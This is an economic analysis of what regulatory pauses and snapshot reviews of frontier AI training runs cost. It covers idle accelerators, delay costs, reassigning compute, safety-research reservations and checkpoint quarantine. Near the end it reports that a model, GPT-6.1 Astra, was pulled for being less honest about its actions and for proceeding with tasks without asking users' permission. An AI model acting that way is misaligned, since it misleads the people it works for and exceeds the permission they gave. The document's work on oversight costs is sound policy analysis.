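| Engineers search for a faulty machine | 8 hours | $1.2 million |
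| The run waits for replacement machines | 1 day | $3.6 million |
| The developer rebuilds its RL environments | 14 days | $50.4 million |

Four hours, or $600,000, is a reasonable allowance for restarting after a planned stop if the training setup stays the same. That adds about 1% to the $50.4 million of accelerator time in a 14-day hold. Restarts add more if the regulator prefers many short holds. Seven two-day holds also total 14 days, but their restarts cost $4.2 million.

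### When the security has to change

The last row of the table covers stops in which engineers have to rebuild the RL environments before training can resume. An RL environment is the software in which the model attempts its tasks, including the tools it may use and the isolated machine ("sandbox") that runs its code. Rebuilding is necessary if the review or an incident shows that the environments are unsafe. After an ordinary hold, the developer can start the same environments again.

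After its July 2026 security incident, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that involved frontier models running code or using tools with possible internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code "fairly quickly", then examined each workload separately. It moved risky workloads behind stronger barriers, so that breaking into one workload would not be enough to reach the internet, and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit.

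On 1 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the pause had already delayed Astra's release by a few weeks. OpenAI described the cost as great but didn't publish a figure.

Better security can also make the rest of the run more expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. If half of the example cluster generates the model's attempts, monitoring would take another 10% of the cluster's capacity, or $360,000 a day. Over the 50 days of training left after the hold, it would cost $18 million, thirty times the allowance for restarting.

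An estimate should count these costs as part of the review's cost only if the review leads to the change. A developer that would have needed the same safeguards anyway is paying for them earlier. If the expected length of the hold already includes a one-in-five chance of 14 days of repairs, adding a separate cost for idle accelerators during the repairs would count that idle time twice.

### Two ways to price a later finish

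The delay cost, D, is what the developer loses per day because the model is finished later. It depends on what happens at the end of the model's commercial life, when a rival's model or the developer's next model takes over most of its sales.

Suppose the successor arrives on a fixed date. Each day of delay then takes a day off the period in which the model earns money, and the developer never gets that day back:

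*D = added yearly revenue × profit margin ÷ 365*

"Added" revenue means sales beyond what the developer's existing models would have brought in. The margin is the share of that revenue left after subtracting the cost of serving the extra customers, but not the cost of training, which the developer pays either way. If a model adds $3 billion a year at a 50% margin, D is $4.1 million a day, and a 14-day hold costs $57.5 million.

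Now suppose the successor is late by the same number of days. The model earns just as much as before, only later. The loss is mainly the time value of money, meaning that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next month because the developer could invest it or repay debt:

*D ≈ total profit over the earning period × yearly discount rate ÷ 365*

With the same revenue and margin, a one-year earning period brings in $1.5 billion of profit. At an assumed discount rate of 10%, D is about $411,000 a day, a tenth of the first result. Doubling the discount rate would double D.

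| Earning period | Total profit | Loss from a 14-day hold if the end date is fixed | Loss if the whole period shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | $201 million | $57.5 million | $0.8 million |
| 6 months | $750 million | $57.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 1 year | $1.5 billion | $57.5 million | $5.8 million |
| 2 years | $3 billion | $57.5 million | $11.5 million |

In most real cases, probably only some of the added revenue depends on a fixed end date, and the rest shifts with the delay. If the split is half and half, D is about $2.3 million a day for the one-year model. When the end date is fixed, a developer can't lose more than the whole earning period, so the loss for a seven-week model stops growing at $201 million, after 49 days of delay.

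### How long a model stays ahead

The most capable models usually hold the lead only briefly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which cites Epoch's analysis.

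The time a model spends in first place in an index is a poor measure of how long it earns money. Customers who have built a product on a model don't switch every seven weeks, and a model in second place can still sell well. Counting a two-week hold as 29% of a seven-week lead can therefore make the hold look more expensive than it is. An estimate that uses the seven-week figure needs at least a check of how quickly sales of earlier models fell after they lost the lead.

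It also matters whether the next model to take the lead comes from the same developer or a rival. According to Epoch's release dates, OpenAI followed GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 after 12 weeks and GPT-5.5 after another seven. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Opus between February and May 2026. A rival has no reason to wait, but a developer replacing its own model may be able to move the replacement's release date. If a hold delays both models equally, the second formula is more accurate.

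Developers seem to care about releasing late. One contributor to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a discussion of how long developers train their models, believes they mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by the delay. This is an informed impression, and the contributor gives no figures to support it.

### What OpenAI's sales show

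Revenue reports from late 2026 give some idea of how much a new model can add to sales. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Its next model, GPT-6.2, had a much weaker reception. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue (roughly, current sales projected over a year) was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier. People familiar with the matter blamed the slowdown largely on GPT-6.2.

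In *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, Reuters could not verify the November figure, but it had reported in October, citing its own source, that annualized revenue reached $50 billion in September. Reuters also cites an earlier Journal report that third-quarter revenue rose about 50% to $10 billion, an increase of about $3.3 billion, or $13 billion at a yearly rate. Only part of this increase can come from GPT-6, because it was on sale for less than a month of the quarter.

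The $3 billion in the worked case is 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is plausible for one successful model. A model that added $10 billion at the same margin would have a D of $13.7 million a day, and one that added nothing would have a D of zero. The reported figures suggest that GPT-6.2's D was closer to zero, at least in its first months, although nobody outside the company can tell how much sales would have fallen without it.

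OpenAI's November revenue was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* calculates from the reported gap that the target was around $62 billion, which leaves a shortfall of about $12 billion. This forecast error is four times the added revenue in the worked case. A reviewer who receives an estimate of D based on a sales forecast should ask for sales figures from before and after the developer's last few releases, and for a range of estimates that includes the case where the new model sells poorly.

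OpenAI launched Astra as GPT-6 a few weeks later than planned, and customers still bought it in large numbers. OpenAI may have lost those weeks of sales for good, or it may have earned the money later. The published figures fit either explanation.

### If every rival has to wait

D is much smaller if all frontier developers face the same hold. Suppose each is held for 14 days at the same stage of its run. The rival model that would have ended the earning period also arrives 14 days later, so the period stays the same length. In the one-year case, the loss falls from $57.5 million to $5.8 million, though the idle accelerators cost each developer as much as before.

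The same rules can still delay some developers and not others. A rival will release its model on time if it has already passed the hold point when the rules take effect, if it is outside the regulator's reach, or if its model is too small to need approval but good enough to attract some of the same customers. The fixed-date formula still applies to the sales these rivals can take. Setting aside wider effects on competition, a hold on one company alone therefore has the highest D.

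### What the developer gains by waiting

AI research continues during a hold, and better training methods can make the rest of the run cheaper. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when waiting pays. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget that wants the most computing done by a deadline, *T*, and has to choose a starting date, *S*. Hardware improves at a yearly rate, *g*, but the developer is stuck with whatever it buys at the start:

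*computing done by the deadline = H × e^(gS) × (T − S)*

Here *H* is how much computing a dollar buys per year at the start. Starting later makes the hardware better but leaves less time to use it. The two effects balance when *T − S = 1/g*, which is the best length for a run. A longer run will do less computing for the same money than one that starts later on better hardware.

With the 2022 figures, the best length for a training run was 3.6 years with hardware progress alone and 1.2 years with progress in algorithms as well. Epoch AI now estimates that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.30 and 1.10 a year, which add up to 1.40, so the best length is now 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

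The example run is much shorter than that, so the efficiency gained by waiting doesn't make up for the lost time. If the deadline is 100 days away, each day of waiting before the start removes 1% of the training time and improves efficiency by only about 0.4%. A hold in the middle of a run helps even less, because the developer already has its chips and benefits only from better algorithms, and only for the remaining training.

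If the computing needed falls threefold a year, it falls by about 4% in 14 days:

*1 − 3^(−14/365) ≈ 0.041*

At the hold point, the example run has 50 days of training left, worth $180 million. A 4.1% saving is $7.4 million, or about two days of training. That offsets roughly 15% of the $50.4 million in idle accelerator time, and the run finishes about 12 days late instead of 14. Epoch's range of twofold to sixfold gives a saving of between $4.7 million and $12 million. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three similar estimates, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

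All of this assumes that the run may adopt the new methods. In a case they added to their analysis in 2026, Sevilla and colleagues assume that the training method is more or less fixed once a run starts, in which case the saving is zero. Readers disputed that assumption in the LessWrong discussion of *The longest training run*, pointing out that a developer can save a run and resume it with an improved learning method.

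They are right about some improvements. Wan and colleagues describe two ByteDance runs in which engineers kept installing faster code, and the share of the chips' theoretical speed being used rose to 1.25 times its starting level in one run and 1.58 times in the other. Most of that gain came from ordinary tuning of code that started out basic, which didn't require a two-week wait. A new model design is much harder to adopt partway through a run, because the existing weights were trained for the old one. The 4% is therefore closer to an upper limit than a typical result.

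The regulator may not allow the changes either. It examined a snapshot from one training process and judged forecasts for that process. If the developer then switches to a method that helps the model learn faster, the model could become more capable than forecast. A reviewer who requires the run to continue as described should also remove the saving from the estimate.

Cheaper hardware doesn't belong in this offset. The developer still has its old chips, and the ownership method already counts the value they lose.

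### A day's delay in drug development

Drug companies have priced delays for decades, and their figures are a useful check. *ADDME*, a 2009 article on drug discovery, quotes data from the Tufts Center for Drug Discovery on the revenue lost when a drug reaches the market late. For a moderately successful drug with $350 million in annual sales, each day's delay costs $1.1 million, slightly more than the average daily sales of $0.96 million.

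This is the fixed-date case. A patent expires on a set date, and cheaper copies then take most of the sales, so each day of delay at the start means one less day of sales before the copies arrive. AI models have no such date. A competitor's release may have much the same effect, but its timing isn't known in advance, and a hold may delay it too. The Tufts figure also measures revenue, while D measures profit. Counting the full $3 billion in the worked case, rather than the profit on it, would give $8.2 million a day, twice the correct D.

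A daily figure based on development spending is far lower. Graham Wylie of the Medical Research Network put the average cost of developing a drug at $200 million to $400 million over about seven years, according to the conference report *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*. He simplified this to $29 million a year, or $112,000 a day. The yearly figure uses the bottom of his range, and the daily figure apparently counts only working days, since dividing $29 million by 365 gives about $79,000.

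By these estimates, a day of lost drug sales is worth around ten times a day of development spending, so a drug company can reasonably focus on lost sales when it estimates the cost of a delay. In the example run, D is at most $4.1 million a day and the accelerators cost $3.6 million a day. These amounts are nearly equal because the idle equipment is so expensive, so an AI developer has to estimate both accurately.

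### Counting the same loss twice

The easiest mistake is to count the same loss twice, as idle chip-hours and as lost revenue. A hold delays the next model that the developer plans to train on the same cluster. An estimator can price this delay either as 14 days of cluster time, or $50.4 million, or as the profit the next model loses by being late. Adding the two is wrong because the cluster time's value to the developer comes from what the models trained there can earn.

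The paused model's delay is a separate loss that can be added to the cost of the cluster time, as long as both figures are based on the same events. If D is calculated as though the developer's next model arrives on schedule, the developer must have found other chips to train it on, and the $50.4 million is what those chips cost. If the next model is also late, the paused model sells for longer, so its D should come from the second formula.

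A developer may also be able to catch up by adding chips mid-run, which Epoch AI believes is possible with some engineering effort. To finish on day 100 after a 14-day hold, the example run has to fit 50 days of work into 36. That takes about 19,400 extra accelerators, assuming the larger cluster works just as efficiently. At $3 per chip-hour, the extra accelerators cost $50.4 million, and there is no delay cost because the model finishes on time.

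| What the developer does | Accelerator time | Delay cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes on day 114 and starts the next project late | $50.4 million | $57.5 million | $107.9 million |
| Rents extra accelerators at $3 and finishes on day 100 | $50.4 million | none | $50.4 million |
| Rents extra accelerators at $6 and finishes on day 100 | $100.8 million | none | $100.8 million |

The table uses the higher D, which assumes a fixed end date. Catching up is then cheaper if the extra accelerators cost less than about $6.40 per chip-hour. With the lower D of the one-year case, the limit is about $3.35. Either way, the developer has to find thousands of suitable chips at short notice and connect them to the cluster, which may be impossible at any price. Adding together the costs of the idle cluster, the replacement chips and the late release gives $158.3 million, but no developer would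 lose that much from this hold.

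## Moving the idle accelerators to other work

A full hold stops the training of one model, but the accelerators still work, and the developer can use them for something else. The recovery share, r, is the part of the cluster's daily value that this other work recovers, from 0 to 1. The daily cost of the stopped accelerators then becomes:

*daily value of the cluster × (1 − r)*

If r is 0.5, the example run loses $1.8 million a day in accelerator time instead of $3.6 million. The paused model is still late, so reassigning the accelerators doesn't reduce the delay cost, D.

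### Jobs that can fill the gap

Inference jobs are the easiest to fit in, because each copy of a model runs independently. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, 25 can hold the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model. Using 32 (four servers) leaves some room for the text being processed. The example cluster could hold about 1,560 such copies, and a fault in one would not stop the rest.

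The notice periods in this table are rough estimates:

| Work | Memory and network | Software | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | A few servers per copy of the model, with a connection to users | Serving software for that type of chip | Hours, if demand is waiting |
| Generating training data | A few servers per copy, plus storage | Inference software and a list of tasks | Hours |
| Evaluations | A few servers per copy | Test suites, with sandboxes if the tests involve tools | Hours |
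| Small experiments | From one server to several hundred | The researchers' own code and data | Hours if the jobs are queued, otherwise days or weeks |
| Training another model | Most of the cluster and its fast network | A training setup tuned for the cluster | Weeks |

Generating synthetic training data is probably the most convenient use of the idle accelerators. Nobody is waiting for the output, so the developer can stop at any time and keep what it has generated. Developers may also want a lot of this data. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 20% of its computing for synthetic training data and 35% for experiments.

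Using the idle accelerators to serve customers helps only if there is unmet demand. Anthropic has said that demand exceeds its supply, but that could change. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time, while its own commitments are fixed. If a hold came during a slump in demand, the developer would already have spare accelerators.

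Training another model uses the cluster most fully, but a large model takes longer than 14 days to train. The developer must either train a smaller model or find another cluster to finish the large one on.

The software also has to run on the paused cluster's chips. Anthropic has built a coordination layer that spreads its work over Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. In its prospectus, the company describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", but also warns that if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that suits them poorly (both passages cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A developer without a coordination layer like Anthropic's may have plenty of waiting work that won't run on the paused cluster.

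With a scheduled hold, unlike an emergency stop, the developer knows the starting date and can queue other work in advance, though it may not know the end date. Suppose that filling the cluster takes a day and clearing it takes half a day. In a 14-day hold, the other work gets 12.5 days, or 89% of the time. In a two-day hold it gets half a day, or 25%, so reassignment is much less useful if the regulator prefers many short holds. If examiners announce their decision a day before it takes effect, the developer can clear the cluster without delaying the restart.

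### Why RL capacity is easier to reassign

Much of an RL cluster already runs inference. The accelerators that generate the model's attempts run separate copies of the model, so engineers can load another model onto them and keep most of the software. They can also move the servers to other work a few at a time.

The accelerators in a pretraining cluster work in step, so when approval arrives the run needs nearly all of them back at once, and one unfinished job can delay the restart. An RL run, by contrast, can begin generating attempts on whatever servers are free. The developer of a pretraining cluster has also paid for a fast network joining all the machines, which small jobs hardly use. The network made up 17% of the cost of a training run in the study by Cottier and colleagues.

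Security measures can reduce RL's advantage. If a developer has isolated its RL cluster from the internet, as OpenAI did for higher-risk workloads, the cluster can't serve customers until engineers reconnect it, though it can still generate data or run experiments. RL's advantage is inferred mainly from how the two kinds of job work, because the only published measurement of reassignment covers RL alone.

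### What OpenAI did with its accelerators in August 2026

That measurement comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). RL computing fell sharply after OpenAI's security shutdown on 20 July, while teams adapted to the tighter restrictions. Until 6 August, most accelerator time in Astra-class RL experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the allocation of accelerators to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, and the allocation to other models rose 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, so the total in the analysed RL workloads was "largely unchanged". OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with substitution and that researchers reported finding other uses for the computing power.

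OpenAI published only percentages, but they are enough to work out how large each group was. If *a* is the share of accelerators that Astra-class work had before 7 August, then:

*0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a*

This gives an *a* of about 0.255, so Astra-class work had about a quarter of the total. For every 1,000 accelerators in the analysed workloads, the changes were:

| | Before 7 August | The following week | Change |
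|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

The total fell by about 2.3%. Rounding the offset to "about 85%" makes little difference, since the fall would be 3.2% with an offset of 80% and 1.4% with 90%.

OpenAI had to find new work for only 15% of the accelerators in this group, and it had about five times as many running other models. A full hold on a run that occupied half of a developer's accelerators would be harder to absorb, because all the other work would have to grow by 85% to use 85% of the idle accelerators. If the run occupied three quarters, the other work would have to grow to about three and a half times its size. The 85% figure therefore applies best to a developer whose fleet is large compared with the paused run.

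Another problem is that the starting level was low. The July shutdown was still depressing RL computing, and work on other models may have been recovering anyway as teams moved to the new environments. If so, some of the 17.2% rise would have happened without the restrictions on Astra, and 85% overstates the substitution. The estimate could also be too low, because OpenAI analysed a single week and researchers may have found more uses for the accelerators later. Some accelerators may also have moved to pretraining or to serving customers, which these figures don't cover.

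The data come from one company, and no outside auditor has confirmed them. They measure the number of accelerators, not how useful the new work was. An estimator can reasonably use 85% as a favourable value for the share of hours refilled when a large developer stops part of its RL work, but not as a value for r.

### From hours to value

Accelerators can be busy with work that hardly matters. The recovery share therefore has two factors:

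*r = h × v*

Here *h* is the share of the paused hours that the developer fills with other work, and *v* is the value of an hour in the new use divided by its value in the paused run. If a developer fills 85% of the hours with work worth 60% as much, r is 0.51, and the loss in the example run falls from $3.6 million to about $1.76 million a day. Over 14 days, the developer loses $24.7 million instead of $50.4 million.

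The 60% is an assumption, and no developer has published a figure for *v*. The table gives the loss of accelerator time in a 14-day hold for a range of values:

| Hours refilled (h) | New work worth 40% as much | 70% as much | Equally valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40.3 million | $32.8 million | $25.2 million |
| 85% | $33.3 million | $20.4 million | $7.6 million |
| 95% | $31.2 million | $16.9 million | $2.5 million |

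Even with 85% of the hours refilled, the loss can range from $7.6 million to $33.3 million. An estimate based only on how busy the cluster was omits the more uncertain factor.

The value is highest when the developer only changes the order of its work. If the cluster would have spent days 101 to 114 on experiments for the next project, and those experiments are ready at day 50, the developer can run them during the hold. It gets the 14 days back when the paused run finishes, and r is close to 1. The developer can't do this with work that depends on the finished model, such as evaluating it or generating data with it.

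In most other cases, *v* should be below 1, because the developer could have given the accelerators to the other work before the hold and chose not to. The first few hundred accelerators may go to jobs that narrowly missed out, but filling fifty thousand will mean running jobs of much lower priority. A reviewer can ask for the job queue from before the hold, since a list drawn up afterwards may include work that nobody wanted.

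Measuring *v* by customer revenue can produce absurd results. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware, or about $6.80 of revenue for every dollar of serving cost. Someone who values training at its rental price and substitute work at this revenue would conclude that the hold makes money.

The two figures are on different scales. The $6.80 is an average over all customers, and the next customer is usually worth less. In an economic model of a laboratory's computing, Gan assumes that the marginal unit brings half the average value, which would reduce the figure to $3.40. Extra sales also take time to arrange, and a developer that signs up new customers for two weeks can't easily drop them afterwards. More fundamentally, a developer that leaves paying customers waiting to train a model must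 expect the training to be worth more than their money, as Gan concludes about Anthropic. An estimator should therefore value both uses by revenue or both by rental price.

### How much work is waiting

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three developers' spending on research computing went into the final runs that produced their models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, the last two being smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

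These are averages over about a year, but a final run is concentrated in a few months. If OpenAI had spent its whole 9.6% on one 100-day run, that run would have taken 35% of its research computing during those 100 days. If the run had been paused, other research would have had to grow by more than half to use all the idle accelerators.

A developer that serves customers can also move idle accelerators to inference. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A training run that took 35% of the research half would occupy 17.5% of all its computing, so if the run paused, OpenAI's other work would have to grow by 21% to use the idle accelerators. That isn't much more than the 17.2% rise that OpenAI achieved within a week, so a large developer could plausibly find other work for most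 of the accelerators idled by a paused final run. This is only a rough check, because the 35% share is from 2024 and the even split is from 2025.

Past spending also doesn't prove that a queue exists. People have to design experiments, and idle accelerators don't add researchers. That constraint may be getting weaker. OpenAI reported that in August 2026 its researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since its records began in January 2025, though it also had far more computing power. By mid-August, coding agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday in its research organization. However, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

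Experiments also use accelerators less efficiently than a final training run does. Denain and Wu note that experiments involve more debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs, while developers try to keep the hardware busy throughout a final run. An allocation record lists an accelerator as reassigned even while it sits idle because of a bug, so a developer that claims a high *h* should support it with measurements of actual use.

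### Renting the accelerators out

A developer without enough work of its own could let another company use the cluster. SpaceX, which trains its own models, does something similar by renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI notes. But those arrangements are large and lasting, while a customer using a cluster during a checkpoint review would have it for two weeks, perhaps with an uncertain end.

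The market should be large enough to absorb the idle accelerators. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Another Epoch AI analysis concludes that most AI computing probably happens outside frontier AI. If so, the 50,000 accelerators in the example run would be less than 0.5% of the world's supply. The harder problem is finding customers who can start at once on that type of chip and don't mind losing it at short notice.

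Renters will expect a discount. If the developer rents out 70% of the cluster for 12 of the 14 days, at half the usual $3, it earns $15.1 million and r is 0.30. Using the accelerators internally gave an r of 0.51 in the earlier example, so renting them out would be the second choice.

A developer's contracts may not allow it to resell idle capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A tenant needs the right to sublet, and a cloud company has little reason to grant that right to a tenant who would compete for its customers. The supplier could take the capacity back and rent it out itself, but a take-or-pay customer only benefits if the contract credits it with the income. Before including resale income in an estimate, an estimator should check the contract for subletting rights, credits and rules about who may use the machines. The developer would also have to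 remove its model weights and data before anyone else used the machines.

### Whether a cheap hold still slows anything

Reassigning the accelerators makes a hold cheaper, but it may also defeat part of the hold's purpose. The developer can use them to improve other models that are nearly as dangerous, or to test methods that will make the paused model stronger when training resumes. OpenAI's total RL allocation barely changed after the restrictions on Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the 85% offset as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. A reluctant developer might choose substitute work that weakens the restriction further.

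At 400 trillion useful operations a second per accelerator, the example cluster performs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 14 days. Epoch AI used a range of 1 to 5 × 10^25 when it estimated the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer could therefore train a complete model with a similar amount of computing during the hold, and with the better methods of 2026 it would probably be much more capable than GPT-4o. The developer wouldn't need permission under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, because the training run would fall below its threshold of 10^26 operations.

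How much this weakens the hold depends on the regulator's aim. If the aim is to examine one model before it becomes more capable, the hold still works, because that model gets no further training. Low costs even help, since a regulator can more easily insist on a review that costs the developer $25 million than one that costs $50 million. If the aim is to slow the whole frontier, a high r achieved through more capability research is a sign that the hold is failing.

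One reply is to apply the same safeguards to the substitute work. OpenAI's monitoring rules already cover all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, so moving accelerators to a model slightly weaker than Astra doesn't avoid the monitoring. OpenAI says its strictest security requirements apply to Astra and to all work related to hacking. These rules reduce the chance of an accident during the hold, but they don't stop the other models from improving.

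A regulator could instead allow only inference. Serving customers doesn't train a model, and research cited by Gan found that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training or inference. But generating synthetic data and attempts for RL is also inference, so a developer could obey the rule for two weeks and finish with a large stock of training material. To prevent this, the rule would have to allow only serving outside customers, which would exclude much of the work that is easiest to start.

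### Reserving the capacity for safety research

The most ambitious option is to reserve the freed accelerators for safety research. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it gave most of its Astra-class RL compute to safety and security tests and moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first.

Gan's model helps test whether a regulator should require this. It assumes that a developer initially uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. It then compares two ways to get more computing for safety research, taking it from customers or taking it from capability research. Reserving computing for safety research during a hold is a short version of the second.

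At the allocation Gan uses for the comparison, moving a unit of computing from capability research to safety cuts the danger by 25% more than taking one from customers. Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability arrives. It also delays the services customers would get from better models, so the choice depends on how much of the computing can serve customers once the frontier work is finished. If all of it can, taking computing from customers gives up less for the same gain in safety, but if none of the extra can, slowing capability research gives up less.

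The answer also changes when research uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing went to uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, though that share includes free users and internal use. On those figures, taking the computing from capability research is the better choice in the model, which supports a reservation.

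There are limits to how much safety research can absorb, however. In Gan's model, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half has diminishing returns:

*learning rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)*

Suppose a hold frees 10% of a developer's computing and all of it goes to safety, raising the safety share from 5% to 15%. The rate of safety learning rises by only 37%, so a 14-day hold produces as much learning as 19 ordinary days. This estimate may be too high for a sudden change, because the formula leaves out the time researchers need to prepare the extra work. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. If a paused run freed another 20% of research computing for safety, the safety teams would suddenly have more than four times their usual amount.

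A reservation is therefore likely to leave accelerators idle and raise the cost. If safety teams can use 40% of the paused hours, and the developer values that work half as much as the paused training, r is 0.2. The 14-day hold then costs $40.3 million in accelerator time, $15.6 million more than with the earlier r of 0.51. A regulator could reduce the loss by reserving only the hours that safety teams can use and letting the developer serve customers with the rest.

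Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, a method that helps a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. Gan tested how well a regulator could do by fixing an allocation before it knew how safety research works. When safety work did not advance capability, the probability of catastrophe was within 0.28 percentage points of the lowest the regulator could have achieved with that knowledge, among the allocations tested. When safety work did advance capability, the gap was as much as 5.9 points if all the freed computing could serve customers. The choice of which safety projects qualify is therefore important for a reservation.

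These numbers come from a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and allocation changes that last for months. It doesn't include 14-day holds or rivals' responses. The advantage of slowing capability research disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes. The model is better evidence for having a reservation than for any particular amount.

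Enforcing a reservation would be difficult with the records that developers keep now. Examiners have to distinguish reassigned work from continued training of the paused model, and a reservation would also require them to distinguish safety research from capability research. Anthropic plans and assesses its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the prospectus passages in Gan, and its 6% estimate relies on best-effort labels. A regulator that wants to reserve capacity would need to agree on the categories with the developer and have it label its jobs before the run reaches the hold point.

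## Reviewing a snapshot while training continues

Reassigning the accelerators makes a stop cheaper, but the paused model is still late. A snapshot review avoids most stops. The examiners test a copy of the model saved on day 50 while training continues. The developer loses no training time if the model passes, but has to discard all the training since the snapshot if it fails.

Testing during training is already normal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes company policies that schedule tests during training, before release and after release, and that set conditions for halting development. A snapshot review adds an outside examiner and requires the developer to stop training at once and return to the snapshot if the snapshot fails the review.

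### From snapshot to verdict

The developer and the regulator need to agree before day 50 on the tests, the results that count as a failure, the deadline, and who can order a stop. They also need to decide whether training must stop if the deadline passes without a verdict. Stopping would turn a slow review into a full hold, while continuing would in effect approve a model that the examiners hadn't finished reviewing.

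On day 50 the developer saves the snapshot, gives the examiners a copy of the weights, and keeps the rest of the training state in case it has to resume from this point. Both sides record the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file, so they can't later disagree about which model the examiners tested. The developer also has to exempt the snapshot from routine clean-up, since training systems often delete old checkpoints to save space.

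Training then continues within stated limits on resources such as computing power and tools. The limits should also cover how the developer uses the later checkpoints. If the day-55 model writes training data for another model, or grades that model's answers, a failed review on day 64 affects the other model too. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier RL training recommend that developers be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) and undo the effects if necessary, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

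If the snapshot passes, the run continues. If it fails, the developer stops training and reloads the snapshot, which takes minutes. The developer can't resume from there until it has fixed what the examiners found.

The developer must also decide what to do with the later checkpoints. A run that saves one every 33 minutes, as Meta's system does, makes about 600 in 14 days. At 14 terabytes each for a trillion-weight model, storing them all in full would take more than 8 petabytes, so the developer will probably have deleted most of them already. Deleting the rest immediately would remove the risk that someone steals or uses them, but investigators may need several to find out when the fault appeared. It is therefore better to quarantine them in encrypted storage that no single employee can open, and delete them when the investigation ends. Records of what the model did should be kept longer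 than the weights. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage for these records, such as write-once accounts.

OpenAI has already had to return to an earlier version of a model. In September 2026 it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. The model was less honest about its actions and went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission. OpenAI hoped to start new RL runs from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by thezvi. If it does, it will have to repeat the RL but not the pretraining.

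### The expected cost

Suppose the review takes *T* days and the model fails with probability *p*. A failure wipes out *T* days of training. The cluster has to repeat them at a cost of *C* a day, and the developer finishes the model *T* days late, which costs it *D* a day in lost or postponed profit. A pass costs nothing, so:

*expected cost = p × (C + D) × T*

For the example run, with a 5% chance of failure and no delay cost, this gives 0.05 × $3.6 million × 14, or about $2.5 million. The other columns use the two values of D for a model that adds $3 billion of revenue a year.

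| Chance of failure | D is zero | D is $0.41 million a day (sales shift) | D is $4.1 million a day (fixed end date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | $0.6 million | $1.1 million |
| 5% | $2.5 million | $2.8 million | $5.4 million |
| 20% | $10.1 million | $11.2 million | $21.6 million |
| 50% | $25.2 million | $28.1 million | $54.0 million |

The formula leaves out the recovery share because the accelerators never become free for other work. It also leaves out repairs after a failure, since a model that fails during a full hold needs the same repairs.

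The $2.5 million for lost training is an average. At a 5% chance of failure, 19 developers in 20 lose nothing and the other loses $50.4 million or more. A company with one large run should plan for that loss, while a regulator that expects to review dozens of runs can use the average.

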